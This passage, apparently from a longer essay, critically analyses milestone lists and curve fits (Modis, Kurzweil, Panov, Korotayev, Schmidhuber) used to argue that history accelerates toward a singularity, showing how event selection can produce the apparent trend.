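The physicist Theodore Modis tried to be more systematic in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). He collected thirteen sets of turning points from scientific sources, including Sagan's calendar, and merged clustered events into 28 "canonical" milestones. The table gives twelve of them, with dates from Modis's *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024). The last two columns are calculated from his dates, and each gap is measured to the next milestone on his full list.

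| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life, formation of the Earth | 4.0 billion | 1.9 billion | 48% |
| First multicellular life | 1.0 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | 80 million | 38% |
| Asteroid collision, first primates | 55 million | 26.5 million | 48% |
| Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million | 57% |
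| Emergence of *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 230,000 | 41% |
| Invention of agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 43% |
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Printing press, New World, scientific method | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Modern physics, radio, electricity, aeroplane | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | | |

Some of the dates look wrong because each is an average over a cluster. The asteroid struck 66 million years ago, not 55 million, and farming is closer to 11,000 years old than to 19,000. These errors hardly matter on a scale of billions of years. The more important figures are in the last column, where a gap is on average 53 per cent of the age of the milestone that opens it, and every gap except the latest is between 35 and 75 per cent.

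Modis wanted to turn the dates into a measure of complexity. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the length of the gap before the next milestone, and then assumed that all 28 milestones are equally important. The complexity added is therefore proportional to one divided by the gap. A milestone followed by a gap half as long is assigned twice the complexity, whatever the event was. Because the rising complexity in his graphs is calculated from the shrinking gaps, it is not separate evidence that the gaps mean something.

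In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) plotted the gaps between his own milestones against their ages on a log-log chart titled "Countdown to Singularity". He found "a reasonably straight line", from the two-billion-year gap between the origin of life and the first complex cells to the fourteen-year gap between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The references he published for it, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, range from papers on carbon particles in Greenland rocks to a pictorial history of the wheel. They support the dates of the events, but none of them addresses why these events belong on the chart and others do not.

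The kinds of milestone change over the course of the list. Several of the biological ones are zoological ranks: the class Mammalia, the superfamily Hominoidea (the apes), the family Hominidae, the genus *Homo*, and then our species and subspecies. Each of these groups lies inside the one before it, so each has to be younger. Later milestones are changes in how whole societies live, such as agriculture and city-states, and then single inventions, such as the telephone and the computer. The range of events grouped into one milestone also changes. Modis's sixth milestone combines the Cambrian explosion, in which most of the main animal body plans appeared, with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which are spread over more than 200 million years. His last combines the Internet with the sequencing of the human genome. If these two milestones are equally important,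 as his method requires, then the Cambrian explosion and the whole settlement of the land by plants and animals together count for no more than the Internet and the sequencing of the genome.

On his blog, *Pharyngula*, the American biologist P. Z. Myers attacked the use of zoological ranks. He pointed out that the cow's lineage has the same sort of divisions, so cattle fit the chart as well as primates do for its first few billion years. Mammals are about 200 million years old, the even-toed hoofed mammals about 55 million, the cattle and antelope family about 20 million, the genus *Bos* a few million and domestic cattle roughly 10,500 years. These gaps shrink as ours do, though only the human line led to technology. If that difference makes the human trajectory special, the evidence for it starts with the technology, a few million years ago at the earliest, and the earlier points on the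 chart add no support.

### How a straight line can come from the choosing

Suppose that someone picks events 4 billion, 1 billion, 250 million and 62.5 million years old, and continues in the same way, each event a quarter as old as the last. The gaps are 3 billion, 750 million and 187.5 million years, and each is three quarters of the age of the earlier event. Fifteen events are enough to get from the origin of life to something that happened 15 years ago. In general, if each event is r times as old as the next, an event of age a has a gap after it of a(1 − 1/r). Taking logarithms gives

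log(gap) = log(a) + log(1 − 1/r),

which on a log-log plot is a straight line with a slope of 1.

This calculation requires only that people name about the same number of events for each tenfold step in age, regardless of what happened. If one notable event had occurred every year since life began, someone choosing milestones this way from the four billion events would still draw the same line.

The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (January 2006) derived this result and suggested why people would choose milestones this way. A list-maker wants to cover a very long period and also reach the present, and a logarithmic timeline is the obvious way to do both. Someone living in 1600 would have found as many major events in the preceding century as we find in the twentieth. We group the events of that earlier century under "the Reformation" but list radio,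 television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, the transistor and the Internet separately. When the blogger plotted the gaps between Modis's milestones against their ages on linear axes, a straight line accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation.

That figure is weaker than it looks, since on linear axes the few oldest milestones dominate the fit. Counting the milestones in each tenfold step of time is more informative. From the most recent to the oldest, the eight steps between 100 years and 10 billion years ago contain 3, 3, 3, 4, 2, 3, 3 and 3 of Modis's milestones. Events scattered at random along a logarithmic timeline would seldom be so even. Part of the evenness must come from the merging, because combining neighbouring events into clusters removes the close pairs. Still, it seems more plausible that people chose about three milestones for each step than that evolution, the Stone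 Age and modern industry all happened to yield that many.

Counting back from today also obscures the spacing of the earliest events. Atomic nuclei formed in the first minutes after the Big Bang, atoms after about 380,000 years, the first stars after one or two hundred million years, and the Sun after about nine billion. These gaps grow enormously, but measured from today the first few events all have nearly the same age, and Modis's list covers the earliest with the single entry "Big Bang and associated processes". Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, accordingly treats the growth of complexity in the universe at large as slowing down for its first few billion years. This doesn't refute the acceleration argument, which usually starts with life, but it shows how much the shape of such a chart depends on whether its maker counts from the Big Bang or from today.

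Real hyperbolic change could also explain why the gaps between milestones are proportional to their age, and no single list can rule this out. If the critical date happens to be near our own, a person living now would see such gaps even in a perfectly fair list. Lists made at different times could distinguish the two explanations. If the change is really hyperbolic, the lists should all converge on one fixed date, but if the pattern comes from how people choose milestones, each list should converge on the date it was made.

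Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) complained that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the present, extended the line to the month of writing, and found that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a log-log plot, because its time axis cannot show the future, and that its purpose was "simply to show that a phenomenon has in fact accelerated in the past". He was right about the axis, and a forecast requires refitting the data on another plot. But the same line would appear if the list-makers had merely picked about the same number of events from each equal stretch of the log time axis, so the chart cannot establish past acceleration either.

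### Schmidhuber's series and the memory explanation

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has, unusually, produced both a striking converging series and the best argument against it. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he took 2040 as the point of convergence and counted back from it in powers of two, using an 80-year lifetime as his unit. Modern humans spread out of Africa 512 lifetimes, or about 41,000 years, before 2040. The bow and arrow followed at 256 lifetimes, agriculture at 128, writing at 64, and Greek democracy at 32. Printing in China came at 16, the Renaissance and European printing at 8, the Enlightenment and the steam engine at 4, electricity and the combustion engine at 2, post-war society at 1, and the personal computer and the Web at one half. He put the error on each date at "not much more than 10 percent".

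The pattern of halving intervals is less demanding than it sounds because it allows an error of 10 per cent either way. An event that should be 640 years before 2040 may fall anywhere from 576 to 704 years before it. On a logarithmic timeline, such windows cover 29 per cent of the whole, so an event picked at random has a better than one in four chance of landing in one, and there are far more than four candidate events per slot. Even so, the slot centred on the year 1400 also contains the Mongol empire, which was at its largest in the late thirteenth century, and the Reformation, which began in 1517, both of which are outside the stated error.

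Schmidhuber warned that his series might reflect his own bias. He was born in 1963, wanted to see the convergence and could not expect to live long past 2040, so he might notice patterns that suited him and overlook the rest. His earlier paper, *The New AI*, introduced a similar extrapolation from the great moments of computing as a "very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking".

He then imagined a historian in 1525. Printing reached Europe in about 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation followed after another 24. If each interval is half the one before, the remaining intervals add up to 24 years, and history converges in about 1540. The historian would also have had other recent events to fill out the pattern, ones that seemed momentous then but that hardly anyone remembers now.

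Schmidhuber's explanation is that people, and perhaps whole societies in their history books, give the same amount of memory to each of a series of intervals that double in length going back in time. The period between two and four lifetimes ago gets as much space as the period between one and two lifetimes ago, although it is twice as long. Only a few important events are remembered. In every age, important events would then seem to come faster towards the present, and he suggested that this might be why there have always been prophets announcing that the end is near. The loss of evidence has a similar effect, since older documents, tools and fossils are less likely to survive.

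The futurists of the last century behaved roughly as this explanation predicts. In 1909, Henry Adams expected thought to reach its limit in 1921. The knowledge doublings that Wilson popularized in 1982 converge on dates from 1977 to 2009, depending on how one continues them. In 2006, Schmidhuber wrote of 2040. The critical date has moved later over time, usually staying within a few decades of the time of writing. This pattern is only suggestive, because anyone who didn't see history converging had no reason to write about it. A proper test would take lists of great events by writers from many periods who had no such thesis in mind, and check whether the events in each list become more frequent towards its writer's lifetime. None of the writers on acceleration discussed here ran such a test.

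### Whether the lists are independent

Kurzweil anticipated the charge that he had picked events to fit his argument. He wrote that the straight line "does not depend on my particular selection of events", and supported this with a second chart that overlaid fifteen lists, including those of Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. The lists disagree about dates and what to include, which thickens the line, but they all follow it. A third chart used Modis's 28 milestones to remove what Kurzweil called the noise.

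The reply does rule out the suspicion that Kurzweil's personal taste produced the line. But fifteen lists are strong evidence only if each could have come out differently, and these have a good deal in common. Two of the fifteen are by Modis, and one of those is an average of thirteen others in the set, so it isn't independent of them. The canonical milestones on the third chart reuse the same material. Another list comes from the engineer Richard Coren, who was not a neutral compiler either. His paper *Empirical Evidence for a Law of Information Growth* (2001) reports that the major changes in life, culture and technology fit his own model of growth.

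Modis, the source of most of the data, objected to this use of it. In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, he accused Kurzweil of neglecting to verify the data or estimate the uncertainties. Boyer's list had come to Modis without dates. All the other sets but one covered only limited periods, because each specialist kept to his or her own field. Several contributors, such as the palaeoanthropologist Phillip Tobias, studied human origins. The number of milestones in a period therefore depends partly on how many experts on that period Modis consulted. This may help explain why the step from 100,000 to a million years ago, in which our species emerged, has the most milestones, with four.

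Using wholly separate sources would not remove a bias that all the compilers share. Schmidhuber observed that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporaries and presumably subject to the same bias. Averaging many lists cancels errors in different directions, such as when one author dates farming too early and another dates it too late, but it does not remove an error that everybody makes in the same direction. If people in general name a few events per tenfold step of age, we should expect their lists to agree widely on a straight line, so we cannot use that agreement to tell whether people do this.

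### Measures that do not depend on a list

A better approach is to measure some quantity at several dates and see whether its doubling time shrinks. The choice of dates cannot produce that result by itself, because an exponential has the same doubling time between any two points.

In a 1983 paper on the prospects for intelligent life on other planets, the palaeontologist Dale Russell proposed one such quantity, the highest level of brain development reached by any animal. He argued that it had risen exponentially through geological time. This is a real measurement, and it covers hundreds of millions of years. But if the trend was only exponential, its doubling time stayed constant, and the acceleration argument requires doubling times that shrink. His curve also tracks only the record at each date. As with the body sizes in the previous section, a record can keep rising without any force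 that favours large brains in general.

Brains grew faster in the last part of the record. Those of our ancestors roughly tripled in three million years, from about 450 cubic centimetres to about 1,350. Kurzweil describes the trend as one cubic inch of brain matter every hundred thousand years, which is linear growth. The trend cannot have lasted long, since a whole human brain would take only eight million years to evolve at that rate. Growth had stopped by 300,000 years ago, as skulls of that age from Morocco had room for brains of modern size. Thirteen of Modis's 28 milestones fall after that date, when brain size, the only biological measure of intelligence in this literature, was flat.

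Max Pettersson's *Acceleration in evolution* (2010) still relies on chosen events, but it gives a rule for choosing them. He arranged nature in "integrative levels", in which the entities at one level combine to form those at the next, and dated the first appearance of each. This is a clear improvement on picking whatever seems important. For the human lineage, he gives rounded dates of 2,000 million years ago for cells with nuclei, 1,000 million for multicellular organisms with specialized parts, 500 million for fish, and 200 million for early mammals, whose suckling of their young he takes as the start of social family life. The gaps shrink from 1,000 to 500 to 300 million years. But fish are multicellular organisms too, and mark a stage in our ancestry more than a new level of combination. Without them, the two remaining gaps are 1,000 and 800 million years, which is hardly an acceleration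 given how uncertain the dates are.

The most useful figures come from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, whose paper *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) defines complexity as energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system per second per gram of its mass. Stars and galaxies have values between 0.01 and 100 ergs per second per gram, and plants and animals between 1,000 and 100,000. For human societies, Chaisson also gives the energy use per person, which is easier to picture. The doubling times in the table follow from his estimates.

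| Society | Years ago | Kilocalories per person per day | Average doubling time up to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australopithecines | 3 million | 2,000 | 2.7 million years |
| Hunter-gatherers | 300,000 | 4,000 | 180,000 years |
| Agriculturists | 10,000 | 12,000 | 6,300 years |
| Industrialists | 200 | 35,000 | 310 years |
| World average today | 0 | 55,000 | |

Here the doubling time shortens three times in a row, by a factor of between 15 and 30 each time. If the comparison ends with the 265,000 kilocalories used by people in developed countries, the last doubling time falls to about 70 years. All the entries are rough, and a single value for hunter-gatherers covers hundreds of thousands of years, but no plausible correction would make the doubling times equal. Energy use per person has grown much faster than exponentially over the human past. This is the best evidence in this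 section for the acceleration argument, and it does not depend on anyone's opinion of what was important.

This evidence is about energy, though, and energy rate density is a doubtful stand-in for intelligence or even complexity. A mouse uses several times as much energy per gram as a resting human because small animals have faster metabolisms, so the measure ranks mice and shrews above humans. The figure for modern society, two million ergs per second per gram, also comes from an odd calculation. It divides the 12.5 kilowatts used by a person in a developed country by that person's weight alone, about 60 kilograms, and leaves out the mass of the cars, furnaces and factories that burn most of the fuel. Including that mass would flatten the recent rise, though energy use per person would have grown just the same.

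Chaisson is sceptical of forecasting and regards evolution as unpredictable even in principle, though he thinks new forms of complexity will inevitably emerge and some may eventually supplant humanity. Eden notes that Chaisson accepts both acceleration and the prospect of superhuman intelligence, but sees no reason to call that step more important than earlier ones. Chaisson also argues that growth in energy use has a limit, because all the energy people use ends up as heat. If the use of non-renewable energy keeps growing at 2 per cent a year, the waste heat alone would warm the Earth by about 3°C in some 280 years. The quantity with the clearest record of acceleration therefore cannot keep growing on this planet for very long.

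### Hard steps

The energy figures cover three million years, less than a thousandth of the history of life. For the long biological part of the chart, a theory proposed by the physicist Brandon Carter in 1983 leads to a quite different expectation about gaps. Intelligent life took about as long to appear on Earth as the Sun takes to burn through a good part of its fuel, yet there is no obvious reason for biology and stellar physics to have similar timescales. Carter proposed that intelligence normally takes far longer to appear than a star lasts, because it depends on one or more hard steps, transitions so improbable that the expected wait for each exceeds the time available. Intelligence therefore never appears on nearly all planets, but observers can only find themselves on one of the rare planets where every step happened in time.

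Suppose n hard steps must occur in order within a habitable period T. The chance that a step with a small yearly probability λ takes a time t is proportional to λe^(−λt). If the expected wait, 1/λ, is much longer than T, the exponential factor stays close to 1 throughout the period, so the step is about equally likely to come at any moment. Among planets where all n steps succeed, every way of dividing up the time is about equally likely. By symmetry, each of the n waits and the time left over at the end have the same average length, T/(n + 1). This length doesn't depend on λ, so on these planets a step a thousand times harder than another takes no longer on average.

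In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson illustrated the point with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases when the burglar opens all five in time, the two easiest locks take about their usual time, the last two take about 0.24 hours each, and about 0.24 hours remain.

If the great biological transitions were hard steps, they should be spread roughly evenly over the Earth's habitable period. The largest entries on Modis's list come fairly close to that. The first eukaryotes appeared 1.9 billion years after the origin of life, multicellular life 1.1 billion years after that, and humans another 1.0 billion years later. The intervals shrink only when one adds the other milestones of the last billion years. Of the 25 milestones after the origin of life, 23 fall within the last 430 million years, where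 even spacing would put two or three. Most of them therefore cannot be hard steps, either because they were easy once the conditions existed or because, like the first flowering plants, they were not steps on the way to humans.

The model also weakens the case for using past gaps, whether even or shrinking, to predict the next step. Even if four hard steps had occurred exactly a billion years apart, a fifth would still have the enormous expected wait that makes a step hard, just as a sixth lock of the 100-hour kind would still take the burglar 100 hours. We would see a completed series however unlikely it was, because we could not be here without it.

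In 2025 Daniel Mills and three colleagues questioned whether there were any hard steps. They argued in *Science Advances* that the great transitions seem improbable mainly because each appears to have happened only once, and that there are other explanations for that. Several lineages may have made the same transition and left no survivors or fossils, or the first to succeed may have occupied the available niches and prevented others from following. On their view the timing depended on the environment. Complex animals need plenty of oxygen, for example, and the atmosphere held too little for most of the Earth's history. Human-like life therefore became possible only recently, and humans appeared at about the time one would expect.

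This removes the expectation of even spacing without restoring a law of acceleration. There was a feedback, since photosynthetic microbes produced the oxygen that later animals breathed. But it took about two billion years to work, and much of the delay came from rocks and oceans, which absorbed oxygen until they could take up no more. Gaps that result from such conditions may shrink or lengthen, depending on which condition changes next. The short gaps after the Cambrian explosion would then show that the conditions for large animals were finally in place, which is no reason to expect later gaps to be shorter still.

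## Fitting a curve to the milestones and reading off a date

If, despite these doubts, the milestones are real and correctly dated, a little algebra turns them into a date for the singularity.

### The time left in a shrinking series

Let D be the length of the last completed gap, and let each later gap be 1/r of the one before it, with r greater than 1. The time left until the gaps run out is

S = D/r + D/r² + D/r³ + …

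Multiplying both sides by r gives rS = D + D/r + D/r² + …, and everything after the first D is S again. So rS = D + S, and

S = D/(r − 1).

If each gap between milestones is half the one before, r is 2 and the time left equals the last gap. Infinitely many milestones fit into that time, so the end of the series is a finite-time singularity. The closer r is to 1, the later the date is. With r = 1.1, the time left is ten times the last gap.

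The Moscow physicist Alexander Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, listed 19 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the information revolution of 1950. He fitted them with the formula

tₙ = t* − T/aⁿ,

where tₙ is the date of revolution number n, T is the length of the whole period, a is the factor by which each phase is shorter than the one before, and t* is the date on which the series converges. The best fit gave a = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15 years.

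A single gap gives a rough version of the same calculation. The last two revolutions on the list, in 1830 and 1950, are 120 years apart, and 120 divided by 1.67 is 72, so the gaps shrink to zero 72 years after 1950, in 2022. Given the stated error in the ratio, this date could fall anywhere between 2016 and 2029.

Panov found it "funny" that 2.67 is so close to the mathematical constant e (about 2.718). The resemblance probably means nothing, because the ratio depends on how finely the list-maker divides history. Merging the revolutions of a perfectly regular series in pairs would raise the ratio from 2.67 to about 7 without changing the projected date. Panov also pointed out that the physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier proposed a factor of 2.5 to 3 for human evolution. This is weak confirmation, because Panov took his periods of human history from Kapitza and the historian Igor Diakonov.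 Both had already concluded that history was accelerating, and Diakonov thought a "singularity of history" was close.

Panov warned that his formula only described a pattern and was unfit for serious prediction of the far future. But he did extrapolate it backwards, to a period he had not used in the fit. It implied that the chemical evolution leading to the first life took 5 to 7 billion years, while the evidence he cited from the Earth allows less than 0.2 billion, so the formula was wrong by a factor of at least 25. Panov kept it anyway and suggested that the chemistry had taken place on older planets, from which life or its ingredients reached the Earth. *Scaling Laws in Biological Evolution*, a conference abstract on this line of research, describes the premises behind such estimates of life's origin as "frankly on the borderline of science fiction".

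### Korotayev's hyperbolas

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, applied a different method to Panov's list and to Modis's list, which Kurzweil had charted. He divided one year by each gap between milestones to get a rate in milestones per year. He then looked for the date that made this rate fit a power of the number of years left until that date, shown as x in the table.

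| List | Milestones per year | Fitted date | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | 2.054/x^1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | 1.886/x^1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

Both exponents are almost exactly 1, so both curves are hyperbolas. The rate is about 2/x milestones per year, where x is the number of years left before the singularity. That is one milestone per century when 200 years remain and one per millennium when 2,000 remain. Korotayev was surprised that Kurzweil had called this pattern exponential, since an exponential has no singularity, and that he had never calculated the date.

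Korotayev wrote that he had serious doubts about both lists, including the choice of events and their dates, but the fits changed his mind. Modis and Panov had worked without knowing of each other, and the original Russian version of Panov's list shared no sources with Modis's. Modis has 27 milestones in the version Korotayev used and Panov has 20, counting one that he added in Russian, and only one event has the same name and date in both lists. It seemed unlikely that the two lists would lead to nearly the same equation by chance.

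An R² of 0.9989 means that the curve accounts for 99.89 per cent of the variation in the logarithms of the rates. Those rates come from gaps between milestones that range from 6 billion years to 45 years, so a curve can account for almost all of the variation by getting the order of magnitude right. Despite the high R², the typical gap on Modis's list is about 20 per cent off the curve, and the worst is off by nearly half.

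Much of the R² is also guaranteed, because a gap that has already ended cannot be longer than the age of the milestone that opened it. If each gap were a random fraction of that age, with anything from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, a list covering the same range of ages would have an R² of about 0.97. To raise that to 0.9989, the gaps need only stay fairly close to half the age, which the habits of list-makers and Modis's merging of clusters could explain.

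A high R² is also weak evidence for a particular date. A plain hyperbola fitted to Modis's list has an R² of 0.9988 with the date fixed at 2010 and 0.9987 with it fixed at 2060. Moving the date by fifty years makes no visible difference to a milestone millions of years old, and most of the variation is among milestones at least thousands of years old.

The date therefore depends on the last few gaps. Fitting a plain hyperbola, with an exponent of exactly 1, to Modis's list gives a best date of about 2027. Leaving out the final gap, from the transistor and the structure of DNA in 1950 to the Internet in 1995, moves that date to about 2003. This dependence also makes the agreement between the lists less impressive, because they are nearly the same at the end and differ most in the age of the dinosaurs and the early apes, which hardly affects the date. Both have a milestone in 1950, and the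 next gap is 45 years on Modis's list and 41 on Panov's, where it ends with the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991.

### Other dates from the same lists

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, refitted both lists and found dates of 2016 ± 3 for Panov's and 2058 ± 18 for Modis's. Fits to Panov's list have now given dates of 2004, 2016 and 2027, and 2027 lies outside the error margins of the other two.

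Part of the difference for Modis's list arises because Bellina and colleagues counted his ages back from 2020, although Modis counted them from 2000. Correcting this error moves their predicted date from 2058 to about 2038. Their method also makes the curve pass exactly through the last completed gap, so each extra year in that gap moves the predicted date about two years later. Dating the Internet milestone to 1990 instead of 1995 would make the predicted date about ten years earlier.

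People in earlier centuries could have made the same calculation. The table applies Panov's ratio of 2.67 to his list as it would have stood after each of the later revolutions.

| Latest revolution | Gap before it (years) | Date when the gaps run out |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and writing, 3500 BC | 5,000 | 500 BC |
| Empires and new philosophies, 750 BC | 2,750 | AD 900 |
| Start of the Middle Ages, AD 500 | 1,250 | 1250 |
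| Printing and manufacture, 1500 | 1,000 | 2100 |
| Steam and electricity, 1830 | 330 | 2028 |
| Information revolution, 1950 | 120 | 2022 |
| Collapse of the Communist bloc, 1991 | 41 | 2016 |

In a regular series, every row would give the same date. The last three rows agree to within 12 years, but the gaps there are so short that a 50% error in the last one would move the date by only 12 years, while the same error in the first row would move it by 1,500. Bellina and colleagues make a similar point about world population. By their account, Charlemagne, using figures up to the year 800, would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon would have predicted one only 30 years ahead.

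### Models that pass the limit

Bellina and colleagues wanted to explain the hyperbola as well as fit it. They started from the "theory of the adjacent possible" of the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which new things arise as combinations of existing ones. Suppose that M elements exist, and that a combination of i of them contributes αⁱ to the rate of innovation, where α is between 0 and 1, so that larger combinations count for less. Adding up all the possible combinations gives roughly (1 + α)^M. Each new element therefore multiplies the rate of innovation by 1 + α. In continuous time the rate ρ then obeys

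dρ/dt = βρ², with β = ln(1 + α),

and the solution is a hyperbola. The fits gave α = 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's.

This shows that a simple feedback could produce the curve. It is not evidence that the feedback did so, because Bellina and colleagues knew of no specific mechanism behind the milestones, assumed the weights αⁱ, and adjusted α to match the data. It is also unclear what it would mean to combine the Cambrian explosion with the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

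Their more original point is that the infinity comes from treating time as continuous. Real milestones arrive one by one, and a model that advances in separate steps has a finite value after every step. Extending Modis's list this way, they put the next milestones at 2045 and 2065, the second after the supposed singularity of 2058. Counting Modis's ages from 2000, as he intended, moves the two dates to 2025 and 2045.

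This does not remove the singularity, however. Each step in the calculation lasts until the next milestone and multiplies the rate by 1.513, so the gaps between milestones still form a geometric series. With D = 45 and r = 1.513, the gaps after the last milestone add up to 88 years, which only moves the singularity to about 2103, or 2083 with the corrected ages. A model with steps of a fixed length, such as a year, does stay finite at every date. But soon after the critical date its rate would roughly square every year, which is hardly more believable than an infinite rate.

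### Modis and the peak of change

Modis used his own list to argue that change is about to slow down. In 2002 he fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to his complexity values, which are inversely proportional to the gap after each milestone. He plotted these values against each milestone's position in the sequence instead of its date, so the word "exponential" is misleading. In his exponential fit, the complexity added is multiplied by about 2.13 at each milestone, so each gap is about 1/2.13 of the one before. The gaps again form a geometric series, which leads to a singularity in ordinary time.

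The logistic curve reaches its midpoint at about 1990. Complexity would then have been growing at its fastest, and later milestones would come further and further apart. In an update written twenty years after the original study, Modis gave these dates for the next five:

| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
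| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The first three logistic dates in the 2002 paper were 2038, 2083 and 2152. They are five or six years later mainly because Modis counted the first gap from 2000 in that paper, instead of from the last milestone, in 1995.

Modis preferred the logistic curve partly because it fitted better. He gave confidence levels of 70 per cent for the logistic and 30 per cent for the exponential. Each figure is the chance of seeing a fit at least that poor if the curve were the right one, so neither curve is ruled out. Chi-squared, the usual measure of misfit, was 28.3 for the exponential and 20.2 for the logistic, which has one more parameter. A drop of that size from adding one parameter would normally count as fairly strong evidence for the logistic.

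But that calculation depends on error estimates that are weakest where the two curves separate. Modis added his own list of milestones because the other compilers had largely neglected the twentieth century. Where only one source gave a milestone, as for the last hundred years, he "arbitrarily" assigned it the average error. The update acknowledges that the curves fit about equally well except at the most recent point, the 45-year gap after 1950, where the exponential implies a gap of about 29 years. If Modis had counted the personal computer as a milestone in about 1980, the last two gaps would have been 30 and 15 years, close to the 29 and 13 years that the exponential implies.

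Modis also tried the method on Coren's list of 13 events and found a midpoint in about 1860. He called this "exceptionally good agreement" with 1990, given how few events there were, though he conceded that the agreement was fortuitous. The 130-year discrepancy is serious for a claim about when change was fastest, because electricity, aircraft, antibiotics and computers all arrived during that period.

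The slowdown is an extrapolation. A logistic curve is symmetrical, so fitting one to a rise adds a matching fall. Only the last milestone on the list comes after the midpoint. The last two completed gaps, of 50 and 45 years, are nearly equal. A steady rate of one milestone every half-century would fit them just as well and would put the next milestone in the 2040s.

In the update, Modis argued that events had settled the matter. The exponential predicted five new milestones by 2021, and he saw none comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. This is a fair objection to the exponential, since five upheavals on that scale in twelve years would have been hard to miss. Its remaining milestones would all have come within a year or two after 2021. The absence of milestones is weaker evidence for the logistic, because the first one it predicts is not yet due.

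Modis also has no rule for recognizing a milestone, so whether a predicted one has occurred depends on who is judging. Korotayev's hyperbola implies milestones in about 2012, 2020 and 2024. A believer could match the first two to the breakthrough of deep learning in image recognition and the arrival of large language models, then look for an event to match the third. Modis suggested that achievements in AI, robotics and biotechnology, along with a mission to Mars, might together make up the 2033 milestone. If historians date the AI part to the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the gap since 1995 will be 27 years, which is twice what the exponential implied and 11 years less than the logistic implied.

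Modis also argued for the logistic on more general grounds. The exponential implied that people born in the 1940s would by 2026 have seen all the change that can ever happen, which he thought contrary to common sense. That is a good reason to reject the infinity, but any curve that stops accelerating avoids the infinity, not only the logistic. The logistic also implies an odd coincidence, since it puts the fastest change in the history of the universe within the same people's lifetimes. Modis himself wrote that this was "as if by some divine artifact".

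The update adds an argument from physics. When cream mixes into coffee, the pattern starts simple, becomes intricate, and ends as a uniform brown. Modis expects the complexity of the universe to rise and fall in the same way. But the analogy gives no timescale for technology. The Earth also receives a constant supply of energy from the Sun, so it need not behave like a closed system.

### Explosion or turning point

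Korotayev, a leading figure in "big history", which studies the cosmos, life and human society as one story, doesn't expect an explosion either. He considers the hyperbola a genuine law of the past, but he reads the date as a sign that the acceleration must end. He draws the comparison with world population, which followed a hyperbola with almost the same critical date until it left the curve in the early 1970s. He thinks the general pace of evolution also began to slow some decades before the date. Others in the field had reached similar conclusions. Sergei Grinchenko had calculated that the singularity occurred in 1981 and interpreted the years since then as a slowdown. David LePoire compares the present to the midpoint of a learning curve, with half of the discoveries still to come.

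In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) expects something more dramatic, a "polyfurcation" around the middle of the century, when the future could branch in several directions. He wrote that Australian, Russian and American researchers had calculated this date independently. Korotayev objected that none of them had obtained it by extrapolating the curve, and that Panov's own calculation gave 2004. Heylighen also expects a transition, to a higher level of organization in which people and their technology form a "global brain", much as single cells once combined into multicellular organisms. He collected forecasts ranging from 2005 to 2062 and settled on about 2040, "give or take a decade or two", but was much less confident in the date than in the transition itself.

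The turning-point reading is partly sound, because a quantity that follows a hyperbola but cannot become infinite must leave the curve before the critical date. But this only sets a latest date for leaving the curve, and growth could then stop, continue at a steady rate, or keep accelerating more gently. Bellina and colleagues add that the models include no resource shortages or other limiting factors, which are what would cause a slowdown. The fitted date therefore gives no information about when a slowdown will start.

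The milestones do not show the slowdown that Korotayev describes. His curve for Modis's list predicts a gap of about 39 years after 1950. The actual gap was 45 years, which is within the usual scatter of 20 per cent. His evidence that the acceleration has ended comes from population, economic output and rates of innovation, which people can measure without agreeing on what counts as a milestone.

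## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the evidence from technology

Computing allows a better test of accelerating change than lists of milestones do. Anyone can work out how many calculations a dollar bought in different years and see whether the doubling time is shrinking. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) did this for the twentieth century and found that the doubling time fell from three years to two, and then to about one by the time he wrote. He took this to be one case of a law that covers all technology and biological evolution.

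### How the law is supposed to work

The law starts from a feedback loop in which each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, which then produce the next stage. Kurzweil's biological examples are DNA, which recorded the results of earlier evolution, and the body plans of the Cambrian explosion, which later animals could reuse while their brains grew. In technology, the methods are tools. In a talk published by Edge, he recalled that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, screwdrivers and wire. By the time of the talk, designers set some high-level parameters and computers worked out twelve levels of intermediate design.

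A second feedback is that people put more resources into developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil holds that this makes the rate of exponential growth itself grow exponentially.

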